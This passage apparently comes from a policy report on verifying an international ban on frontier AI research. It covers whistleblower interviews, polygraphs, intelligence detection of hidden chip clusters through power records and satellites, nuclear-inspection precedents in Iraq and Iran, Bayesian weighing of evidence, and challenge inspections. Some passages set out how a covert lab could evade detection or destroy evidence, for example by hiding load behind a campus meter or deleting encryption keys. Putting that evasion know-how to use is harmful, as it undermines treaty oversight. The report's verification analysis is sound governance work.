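Interviewers learn more by asking about details they can check than by asking whether someone has broken the agreement. They can ask what the person worked on in March, who reviewed the code, and which machines it ran on. Two colleagues who have rehearsed a story may agree on its main points but contradict each other on details they didn't prepare.

An honest employee can also expose a violation without knowing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff the laboratory's own declarations about their work. The employee would read them on a computer that both sides supervise, with the screen turned away from the supervisors. Someone who maintains the customer service system might see that the laboratory has declared 490,000 chip-hours for it and remark that the system never uses more than 460,000. The laboratory might send impostors or people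 who know nothing. To catch them, inspectors could check publication records and ask questions that anyone in the job should be able to answer. Each impostor would also be another person who could report the deception.

The draft agreement allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This could help stop a foreign interviewer from recruiting a spy or collecting trade secrets, but a researcher is unlikely to accuse the government in front of one of its officials. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists without official observers and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recording that could prove to their government that they had revealed nothing. Interviews would protect people better if nobody could choose to have an observer, because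 asking to speak alone can itself arouse suspicion.

Inspectors could put the question to staff more often and at less cost by using the signed statements that Scher proposes for declared laboratories. If a laboratory chooses the five signatories, it can choose people who know nothing. Suppose inspectors instead draw the five at random from a staff of 500, of whom 20 know about a secret project. Each draw has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. With a new draw every quarter, the chance that an insider must lie in writing or refuse to sign reaches about 81 percent after two years. Some would lie, but they would have to do so deliberately, and inspectors would know to interview anyone who refused.

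### Polygraphs

A reliable lie detector would make all these methods much stronger, but none exists. A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while someone answers questions, and the examiner looks for reactions that may indicate a lie. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their personnel. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. The council found that among people who had not learned to beat the test, questioning about a specific event, such as a known theft, could separate lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfectly. It expected lower accuracy when an employer screens staff without a particular incident in mind, which is how inspectors would mostly use the test.

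The council considered an example with 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. If the examiner sets the test to catch eight of the spies, it also flags 1,598 innocent people. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms to 39 but lets eight of the ten spies pass. Applied to 5,000 AI researchers, including five violators, the first setting would catch four and put about 800 innocent people under suspicion.

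Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, and would like research into better lie detection. In the council's example, someone who fails at the first setting is about five times as likely to be a spy as a randomly chosen employee, but the chance is still only one in 200. That might justify a second interview, but hardly a search. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their case is stronger, because a violator could also use the detectors to check whether its own staff had spoken to inspectors. A very accurate detector might do more to protect covert projects from whistleblowers than to help anyone find those projects.

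### False and malicious reports

A large reward also attracts false reports. An employee might invent a violation to get money, obtain asylum or hurt a former boss. Rafid Ahmed Alwan, the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.

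A rival government or company could send a false informant to trigger a search of a competitor's laboratory, hoping to learn something from the inspection or just to halt the lab's work for a week. If each false report led to a challenge inspection, 20 of them would use up a country's allowance for the year.

Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only after inspectors have independently confirmed a report. This would remove much of the financial incentive to lie, but it would not deter people who lie out of spite or informants paid by a state. Punishing every false report would deter some of them, but it would also discourage honest engineers, who may have seen only part of a project and could be wrong about its purpose. The draft agreement protects people who report in good faith, so the parties could punish only those who knowingly lied, although this is hard to prove.

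Inspectors can filter many reports by asking for a detail that they can check easily. A claim that a laboratory is doing secret research might take a full inspection to test. But if an informant says that the experiment ran on chip 417 on the night of 12 March, labelled as customer service, inspectors can open one entry in the laboratory's sealed log and compare it with the power record.

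## Searching for undeclared projects with intelligence agencies

Inspectors can open a sealed log only if they know the laboratory exists. If a covert project keeps no log and nobody on its staff comes forward, other governments have to find it themselves. Scher distinguishes watching known targets from looking for unknown ones. An agency can intercept a former AI company's messages and follow its money and staff, but to find an unknown project it first has to work out who might be doing the research. Scher expects finding these projects to be harder than finding past secret weapons programmes, because the only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and the research needs few of them.

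How hard it is for intelligence agencies to find an undeclared project depends mostly on the project's size. Five researchers testing new training methods on 16 H100s at a state university would probably be harder to find than a ministry project with 50 people and 10,000 chips at a secret site.

### What a hidden project gives away

Both projects need chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That is enough for 100 sites like the ministry's, or for about 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

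Smuggled chips are especially hard to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, but indictments and investigative reporting account for only about 300,000, so more than half may have left no public trace. An agreement would oblige China to help stop the smuggling, which should reduce it unless the Chinese state is the buyer.

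Electricity use could reveal even small clusters. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as some 20 American households. That practically rules out hiding them in a private home. Offices and shops use much less power at night, but chips in constant use draw the same amount all day. In one set of measured buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had such a flat pattern. If that share held for all 492,000 or so American buildings of this size, inspectors would have about 3,900 to visit.

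Utilities have found loads this small before. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at 4,000 sites at the peak. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

The university researchers could avoid this kind of detection by putting their chips behind the campus meter. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips it hides. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, inspectors would need to visit about 30,000 possible hosts a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. This is similar to the number of workplace safety inspections in the United States. But the estimate is for training runs spread over many sites, which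 are easier to detect than a single cluster. If 100,000 buildings could be hosts, inspectors would need to visit about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 hidden clusters, but 95,000 if there were only one cluster.

Researchers can also leave their chips idle between experiments, which makes their power use less steady. A government could use the local utility's power records to look for a private group's project, but a foreign agency would have to steal those records to check on that government.

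The ministry's site is more exposed because satellites can see its cooling equipment. Published estimates suggest that the chance of detection falls steeply as sites get smaller. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one of 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

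These estimates mostly concern sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They do not estimate the probability of finding one. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state could therefore power a large site without connecting it to the grid.

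Orders for other equipment might reveal a very large programme. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that unexplained delays in deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers would be a sign that China was diverting them to its own data centres. Such delays could also have many commercial causes.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that analysts may study a data centre fully and still not know who uses it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states acting alone can learn the broad outline of a rival's investments in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of its computations, which are what matter for a research ban.

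An agency can learn more from messages and files. The report in TIME also says that AI laboratories cannot keep out thieves with a state's resources, so a rival's hackers might be able to read a declared laboratory's experiment logs. A covert project would probably keep its computers off the internet, but the ministry would still have to recruit and pay people, and 50 phones that go silent at the same address every morning are a clue. The university group would leave fewer of these signs because it can work in one room on its existing salaries.

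A human agent inside the project could explain what the experiments are for, but recruiting one is slow and dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned between 18 and 20 of the CIA's sources from 2010 to 2012. The losses did lasting damage to American intelligence in China, the country it would most need to watch under an AI agreement.

### Following the experts

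An agency that cannot find the chips might look for the people. Scher and colleagues offer several estimates of how many there are.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People one research head would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

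The lowest figure comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, who then led an AI research laboratory at Amazon. The figure of 5,000 is a rough extrapolation by Scher and colleagues, who nearly doubled the 2,708 names on the published contributor lists for six models to allow for companies that publish no such list. Scher's paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the number of people relevant to frontier development.

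By a common rule of thumb, following one person around the clock takes about 20 officers. Following Luan's 150 people would take 3,000 officers, which a large state could manage at home but hardly abroad. Following the 5,000 would take 100,000 officers. For most researchers, an agency could only check where they work, what they publish and when they travel.

People also disappear from view for innocent reasons. If 2 percent of the 5,000 retired, fell ill or joined a secretive start-up each year, analysts would have 100 cases to explain. A covert project that recruited another 20 would raise the total to 120. Analysts would do better to look for clusters, such as six former colleagues who left their jobs in the same spring and moved to the same city.

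A state can prevent even that by leaving people in their jobs. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's nuclear weapons work, also taught physics at a university in Tehran. Researchers who spend two days a week on a secret project would still appear on their university's payroll and at conferences. Tracking employment is therefore better at detecting a new institute than at detecting second jobs. It will become less useful if AI systems take over the research.

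Governments can give experts a reason to work openly. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so its funders knew where the scientists worked. Many AI researchers would lose their jobs under a ban, and paying them to do permitted work might be cheaper than looking for them later.

### What silence reveals

Agencies can also read what researchers publish. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, systematically collects scientific literature, and Scher thinks a verification body could easily do the same for AI. Monitoring publications would catch people who publish banned results out of conviction. It might also catch a careless group that reports training a medical model with half the usual computation and doesn't explain how.

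The most famous discovery from scientific literature came from noticing that papers were missing. In 1939 physicists disagreed about whether to publish their work on nuclear fission. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes Edward Teller's account of trying to persuade Niels Bohr that they should keep their results from the Nazis. Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Teller's side prevailed, and during 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on fission.

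In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while stationed in Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading Western nuclear physicists, who had been publishing on fission two years before, had stopped. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too. The government restarted its uranium research that September.

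Flyorov was right, but he noticed the silence well over a year after it began, and he could not tell from it where the project was or how far it had got. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in the autumn of 1941, so historians disagree about how much his letter mattered.

His inference worked because silence was unusual. If a field goes quiet 90 percent of the time when a secret project exists and 5 percent of the time when none does, silence multiplies the odds of a secret project by 18. AI companies, however, already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. If a company with a covert project stays silent 95 percent of the time and one without stays silent 80 percent of the time, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

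Under a ban, a halt in publications would be even weaker evidence of a secret project, because law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing banned research. Flyorov's method might still work for individual researchers in permitted fields. If four interpretability specialists who each published every few months all stopped at once, an analyst should ask what they were doing. But a government that knew about the method could publish old results under their names, or have an AI system write new papers for them.

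### Iraq's programme before 1991

Past nuclear weapons programs are the best available evidence on how long a state can hide a large technical project. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stockpiles with high confidence but that undeclared weapons and material could still exist.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. It relied mainly on huge electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that foreign analysts considered obsolete. Some of the work took place in buildings that the inspectors did not inspect at Tuwaitha, a research centre they were visiting.

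When American bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, planners had listed two nuclear targets. Inspectors later identified more than 20 nuclear sites. After the war, a defector described the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying them away while guards fired warning shots. The enrichment programme had stayed secret for about nine years, although thousands of people worked on it. Inspectors learned only in 1995 that Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel.

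According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the discovery showed the limits of inspecting declared facilities. The agency's standard agreements gave it little ability to look elsewhere. One explanation, reported in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), is that negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and volunteer the information, though the paper warns that experts offer little evidence for such explanations. Intelligence agencies did not find most of Iraq's secret facilities.

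### Iraq in 2003

Twelve years later, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake. They said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme, and they invaded in March 2003. The search that followed found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons that year, but had kept too few records to prove it.

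CIA analysts believed Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. AI chips would cause many more disputes of this kind, because the same chip can be used to forecast the weather, run a chatbot or test an optimiser.

Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), commissioned by the British government, examined how the country's intelligence agencies had gone wrong. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but the evidence was thin and there were problems with several important sources. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had withdrawn one main source's reports as unreliable. Another main source had passed on claims from a contact whose reports were now in doubt. The informant Curveball's reports on biological weapons,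 which came through a foreign service, were seriously flawed. The two main sources that MI6 still trusted had given less alarming reports than the others.

Butler also found that analysts tended to overreact to earlier errors. After missing so much in 1991, they came to accept worst-case estimates, often without the original caveats. Analysts monitoring an AI agreement could overreact in the same way. If they learned that a covert laboratory had escaped detection for years, they might see the next unexplained chip purchase as proof of another.

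### Iran

Iran began secret research on centrifuges in 1985 and started building two enrichment plants at Natanz in 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and satellite images showed construction too large to dismiss easily. Western agencies had suspected Iran for years, but the IAEA confirmed the centrifuge programme only in 2003. Inspectors had missed the research for about 17 years, whereas the plants became public within about a year of construction starting.

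Work on the weapon itself was easier to hide. According to the IAEA's final assessment in 2015, Iran had a coordinated weapons programme until the end of 2003 and did some further work until 2009. The United States obtained electronic files about the programme in 2004 and shared material with the IAEA in 2005, after the main effort had ended.

| Programme | Time before exposure | What exposed it | Would five AI researchers leave the same sign? |
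|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment | About 9 years | A defector, then the magnets | Someone could defect, but they have no large machines |
| Iran's plants at Natanz | About 1 year of construction | An exile group and satellite images | No |
| Iran's weapons design | At least 4 years | Leaked files | Yes, if they keep files |
| Iran's underground plant at Fordow, announced in 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence on the site | No |

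Weapons design was the part of Iran's nuclear programme most like algorithmic research. A few specialists did much of it with computers and laboratory equipment, and it was discovered because somebody obtained their files. But Iran also needed enriched uranium, so foreign agencies had something physical to look for. Researchers who have developed a better optimiser need nothing comparable until they want to train a large model.

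### Evidence that belongs to someone else

The draft agreement does not give the verification body spies or satellites of its own. Scher and colleagues think doing so would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch one another. The body would receive whatever states chose to report. An intelligence agency that found a covert project would still have to convince other governments.

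Some parties would be better able to detect undeclared projects than others. The United States and China have large intelligence services, while most other countries would have to rely on what those two tell them. Even the United States seems to need better methods, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. An agency can also choose to report a rival's laboratory but not an ally's.

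Agencies rarely show how they know something, since a single document may identify the person who copied it. They usually share secrets on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on. The draft agreement cites this practice as a precedent, but its rule against withholding anything from the United States or China creates the same problem for agencies as it does for whistleblowers. If the CIA knew that China could read its report on a hidden Chinese laboratory, it would probably remove everything useful first, or not report the laboratory at all. If the rule had an exception, the accused government would have to answer evidence it couldn't see.

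The IAEA faced much the same difficulty over Iran. It received more than 1,000 pages from one government and further information from about ten others. Some governments would not let it give Iran copies, and Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency compared them with interviews, satellite images and its own records of Iran's purchases, and checked whether the names, dates and technical details agreed. In November 2011 it judged the information credible overall. Iran admitted working on a fast-acting type of detonator but said it was for other purposes. The agency issued its final assessment in December 2015, ten years after first receiving the material.

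The IAEA rejected another set of documents much faster. In early 2003 the United States gave it papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with public information about Niger's government, found glaring errors, and announced in March that they were forgeries. An international body therefore doesn't have to take its informants' word when their evidence contains something it can check.

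Documents about AI research might give inspectors fewer physical facts to check than documents about nuclear weapons. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of Iran's weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran and shared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors later took samples at a site Israel had named and found particles of processed uranium. An experiment on an optimiser leaves no particles to sample, and a forger could use an AI system to write believable code, emails and test results. Inspectors would need a physical fact to check, such as the serial number of a chip that the manufacturer had sold to a hospital.

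A useful tip can therefore be as short as an address. Inspectors can collect their own evidence there, and the agency doesn't have to reveal its source. Intelligence from member states helped prompt the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was informative, but the inspectors still could not see what was inside the suspected sites.

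Cooperation with intelligence agencies can also damage the inspectors' reputation. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced the inspection body later that year. Chinese officials would remember that case when American inspectors asked to enter China's laboratories.

### Rules against hiding

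Arms control treaties have protected some kinds of spying since 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or deliberately hiding things from them. The draft AI agreement copies these rules almost word for word.

The rules against interference and concealment were fairly simple to apply to missiles, since each side knew it must not blind the other's satellites or cover its own silos. They were harder to apply to the radio signals from missile tests, which Soviet engineers encrypted and the Americans wanted to read. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption that impeded verification, but the two sides could still argue about when it did. START I, signed in 1991, banned nearly all encryption of these signals and made each side hand over its recordings.

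AI laboratories encrypt almost everything to keep out thieves. If encryption counted as deliberate concealment, every laboratory would be in breach, and a ban on encryption would expose their models to anyone who could intercept the traffic. The rules would work better if they prohibited specific acts, such as disguising cooling equipment, falsifying power records or moving chips to avoid satellite detection. The 1972 treaty similarly exempted existing construction practices from its rule on concealment.

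The protection also applies only to methods consistent with international law. Satellites clearly qualify, but a state could still arrest a foreign agent or expel a hacker from its network. The draft would therefore give much more protection to methods that can find a large building than to methods that could reveal what a few researchers are doing inside it.

### Sting operations

An agency can also run stings. Scher suggests using them to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to rent chips to one. Police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people who try to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction.

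An undercover officer might offer to sell 64 H100s for cash without asking what they are for. Even if few people respond, others have to wonder whether the next offer is real. If 5 percent of illegal offers come from the police, someone who accepts 20 offers while assembling a cluster has a 64 percent chance of dealing with the police at least once. But the five university researchers already have their chips and trust one another, and a ministry can recruit from its own staff. Stings are therefore most useful against a private group that has to buy chips from strangers or recruit them as partners.

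Investigators can also test the controls. In 2007, investigators working for the US Congress set up a sham company and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive material within 28 days. They then altered the licence so that they could order more than it allowed. A similar test would show whether a chip dealer checks its customers.

In an agreement between rivals, one side's intelligence agency could mistake the other's sting for a real covert project. A government caught running a secret laboratory could also claim that it was a sting. To guard against both problems, police could deposit a hash of each plan with the verification body before they begin, and reveal the plan if anyone makes an accusation. The body would learn nothing from the hash, so it could not leak the operation. Courts would still have to decide whether the police had talked someone into a crime they would not otherwise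 have committed.

### Would intelligence be enough?

The argument that searches by intelligence agencies would be enough is that a new training method gives a state little advantage until it trains a powerful model. Training one probably takes many more chips than the research did, and the state would have to hide a building, a power supply, purchases and staff from a rival looking for all of them. If each of five detection methods had an independent 20 percent chance a year of exposing the project, the chance that at least one succeeded within two years would be 89 percent. Much lower odds might well deter a government, since it would not know what sources its rival had.

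The calculation is optimistic because the methods are not really independent. One competent security service protects the project against all of them. Some states have also hidden thousands of workers for years. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification. They say a state can use it without the other's consent, but its effectiveness is unclear and third parties would struggle to check its findings.

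If each detection method had a 2 percent chance a year of finding the university group, the same calculation would give only an 18 percent chance of exposure within two years. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips the group needed to make further progress, so it might never have to build anything as visible as the ministry's site.

Intelligence is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training project, but a poor one against the research that comes before it. Agencies would also have to work much faster than they have in the past. Sixteen H100s can finish a 10^22 FLOP experiment in one to three weeks, depending on their efficiency. The plants at Natanz took about a year to become public, even though they were visible from space.

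## Weighing weak evidence and acting on a suspicion

Inspectors who suspect a secret laboratory will rarely have proof. They may have an informant's story, an office that uses as much power at night as by day, and a researcher who has stopped publishing. Each could have an innocent explanation, so inspectors have to work out how likely a violation is and what they may do about it.

As with polygraphs, most people who come under suspicion will be innocent, because violators are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the ban. A screen of job records, travel and publications catches 80 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It flags 16 violators and about 400 innocent people, so only about 4 percent of those flagged are guilty.

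The screen is still useful because it cuts the number of people inspectors have to look at from 20,000 to about 416. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 13 violators and eight innocent people on the list, but the two checks together would have missed seven other violators. These figures also assume that the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. A researcher who takes leave to look after a sick parent may stop publishing, move to another city and miss every conference, and so be flagged by both checks.

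### Three reports about one building

Suppose inspectors already see a 5 percent chance that a certain building houses a covert project. One agency then reports that the building's power use never drops, another reports that former AI company staff have moved nearby, and an informant describes the experiments. Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving it if the project exists divided by the chance of receiving it if there is no project. Say the ratios are 3, 4 and 5. If the reports are independent, inspectors can multiply the starting odds by all three:

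odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 3 × 4 × 5 ≈ 3.16

Odds of 3.16 to 1 equal a probability of 76 percent. But perhaps both agencies were repeating what the informant had told them. Inspectors would then have only one piece of evidence, and the strongest ratio alone gives a probability of 21 percent. The wrong judgement on Iraq in 2003 is a good reason for them to check for this first. Agencies rarely name their sources, so inspectors may have to ask a narrower question, such as whether an agency measured the power use itself or heard about it.

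The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI projects.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that the project exists |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Each ratio is a third lower | 48% |
| Inspectors start from 1 percent | 38% |
| Inspectors start from 20 percent | 94% |
| All three reports come from one source | 21% |

Rival governments will probably disagree most about the starting probability. An American official who begins at 20 percent and a Chinese official who begins at 1 percent could accept all three ratios and still end up at 94 and 38 percent.

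Five percent is also far too high if inspectors found the building by searching through thousands of others. If one of 100,000 buildings hides a cluster, the same three reports raise a building's chance of hiding it to only about 0.06 percent. Before inspectors collect reasons to suspect a site, they should therefore record why they first looked at it.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure inspectors need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let p be the chance that the project exists, B the benefit of acting if it does, and C the harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting makes sense if

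p > C / (B + C)

If searching an innocent laboratory does a ninth as much harm as finding a real project does good, a search is justified once the probability that the laboratory is hiding a project reaches 10 percent. If bombing an innocent laboratory does 19 times as much harm as bombing a guilty one does good, the threshold for an attack is 95 percent. Inspectors who can't tell whether the probability is 21 or 76 percent could therefore justify a search but not an attack.

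The easiest step is to ask for an explanation. Under the draft agreement, a government must acknowledge such a request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. In its answer, the government might say that the building contains a weather-forecasting cluster and supply the chips' serial numbers for inspectors to check.

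If inspectors still have doubts, they can interview staff and look more closely at related sites. Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily checking more of a suspect organisation's staff, chips and computing jobs than inspectors could check at every organisation. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they re-measure a plant's whole inventory after an ambiguous finding. Re-measuring is slow and expensive, which gives the plant a reason to keep better records.

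In a search, inspectors can take files and computers instead of relying on what people tell them. Scher suggests international search warrants, because domestic police might protect their own side and foreign police might overreach. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant.

If the evidence is still ambiguous after all this, Baker and colleagues would, in extreme cases, let inspectors demand that some or all of a party's declared AI clusters be switched off while they investigate. This would stop any violation on those machines, at a high economic cost, but would not affect a hidden site. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a government can't escape punishment by dividing a major violation into several doubtful ones. If a government is involved in four unrelated incidents, each with an even chance of being a violation, there is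 a 94 percent chance that at least one was a violation.

The usual practice of asking for an explanation before inspecting a site has a serious drawback when the evidence is digital, because it gives a violator time to destroy the evidence. Asking first makes sense at a declared laboratory that has already deposited hashes of its records. At an undeclared site, inspectors would do better to ask for an explanation only once they have arrived.

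### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member that suspects another of a violation request a challenge inspection of any place in that member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. Its Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote to do so within 12 hours.

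Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation: if the United States knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to hit them with missiles in April 2018, why didn't it request an inspection? One likely reason is that the United States wanted to punish an attack that had already happened, which an inspection could not do.

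Governments have other reasons not to request an inspection. A country that requests one has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence and may retaliate by requesting its own inspections. Countries can usually raise a concern privately with much less risk. The long disuse of these inspections probably makes governments more reluctant, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington organisation, has urged member countries to set a precedent.

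The Washington Post reported evidence that Sudan's authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up lists of targets. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), the OPCW's director-general said on 23 November 2026 that some members had asked for clarification, and she urged countries with information to share it. The OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to investigate.

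Sudan has had a seat on the council examining the allegations. Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, reports that members have approved a new group of African countries that excludes Sudan for the term starting in May 2027. On a large council, a single accused member can't block an inspection.

The draft AI agreement would give an accused country much more power than the chemical convention does. Scher and colleagues modelled its challenge inspections on the convention's, but reversed the voting rule. An inspection would go ahead only if every member of the agreement's Executive Council approved, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a friendly country's. The accused and the accuser would also both have to approve the inspectors.

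A veto would at least give the other side some evidence of guilt. If 90 percent of guilty governments and 30 percent of innocent ones would use their veto, a veto has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of guilt from 76 percent to 90 percent. The ratio can't be very high, because an innocent government might use its veto to protect military secrets.

The draft could make it legally easier for a government to bomb a data centre than to inspect it, because an inspection can be vetoed. A party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work aimed at superintelligence may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. Except in an emergency, parties should treat such actions as a last resort and try sanctions or other measures first. The agreement would be safer if the accused had no vote on an inspection, though the United States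 and China might refuse to sign it on those terms.

### What survives several days' warning

Chemical inspectors can give several days' warning and still find evidence, because chemicals leave residues. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It can negotiate over the site's boundary and take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them in, for a total of five days. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air and soil samples around the edge and watch the exits.

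The treaty also lets the host remove sensitive papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, although the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it conceals is innocent. Inspectors may not search people as they leave. These rules work well enough when the evidence is a tank or a contaminated floor, but in an AI inspection the evidence would be the same papers and computers that the rules let the host remove or log off.

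The draft agreement is stricter, requiring the host to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision and allowing officials to search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But if the accused sits on the council, it hears about the request before the 24 hours begin. If the accuser first asked for clarification and waited for the answer, the laboratory has had at least six days to hide evidence. It can send files abroad over the internet or carry them out on a memory card. If its disks are encrypted, it can make them unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. Sixteen H100s typically fit in two servers, which a few people could load into a van.

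Inspectors would have to rely mainly on records outside the laboratory's control. The power company's meter may show that the building's steady load stopped on the evening of the request. The internet provider may have recorded a huge data transfer that night, and the manufacturer may know which chips it sold to the building's owner. Inspectors might also find empty racks, unusually heavy cooling, newly erased disks and five people who cannot convincingly explain what they did over the past year. This evidence could expose a hidden cluster, but it would rarely show which optimiser the laboratory had tested on it.

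Finding nothing at an AI laboratory would therefore prove little. Suppose inspectors would find evidence at 95 percent of guilty chemical plants but only 30 percent of guilty AI laboratories, and never at innocent sites. If they were 76 percent sure of a site's guilt beforehand and found nothing, their suspicion would fall to 14 percent for a chemical plant but only to 69 percent for an AI laboratory. An innocent laboratory would still be under suspicion after the search, and its government would be less willing to accept another.

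The agreement could require every site to keep its logs and disks intact from the moment anyone raises a concern, and treat deletion as a violation whatever the files contained. Inspectors would then only have to prove that someone had deleted records. A state hiding serious research might still choose to delete the evidence and accept the lesser charge, so the penalty would have to be severe.

### Detecting a violation in time

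No combination of these methods will catch every experiment on a few chips. Arms-control officials have usually set a lower standard, called effective verification. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze explained to senators considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that, under this standard, the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

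What counts as significant depends on the weapon. According to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, a handful of Scud missiles filled with nerve agent or powdered anthrax would have been significant in Iraq. UN inspectors there also did not know how far weapons research had got, and they could not find out by counting missiles.

Inspectors verifying a ban on algorithmic research could ask how much sooner a secret discovery would let someone train a dangerous model. Nobody knows how much computation such a model would take. Suppose it is 10^27 FLOP with the methods known when the ban began. The table shows how long the training run would last if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed.

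| H100s available | No secret progress | Tenfold efficiency gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
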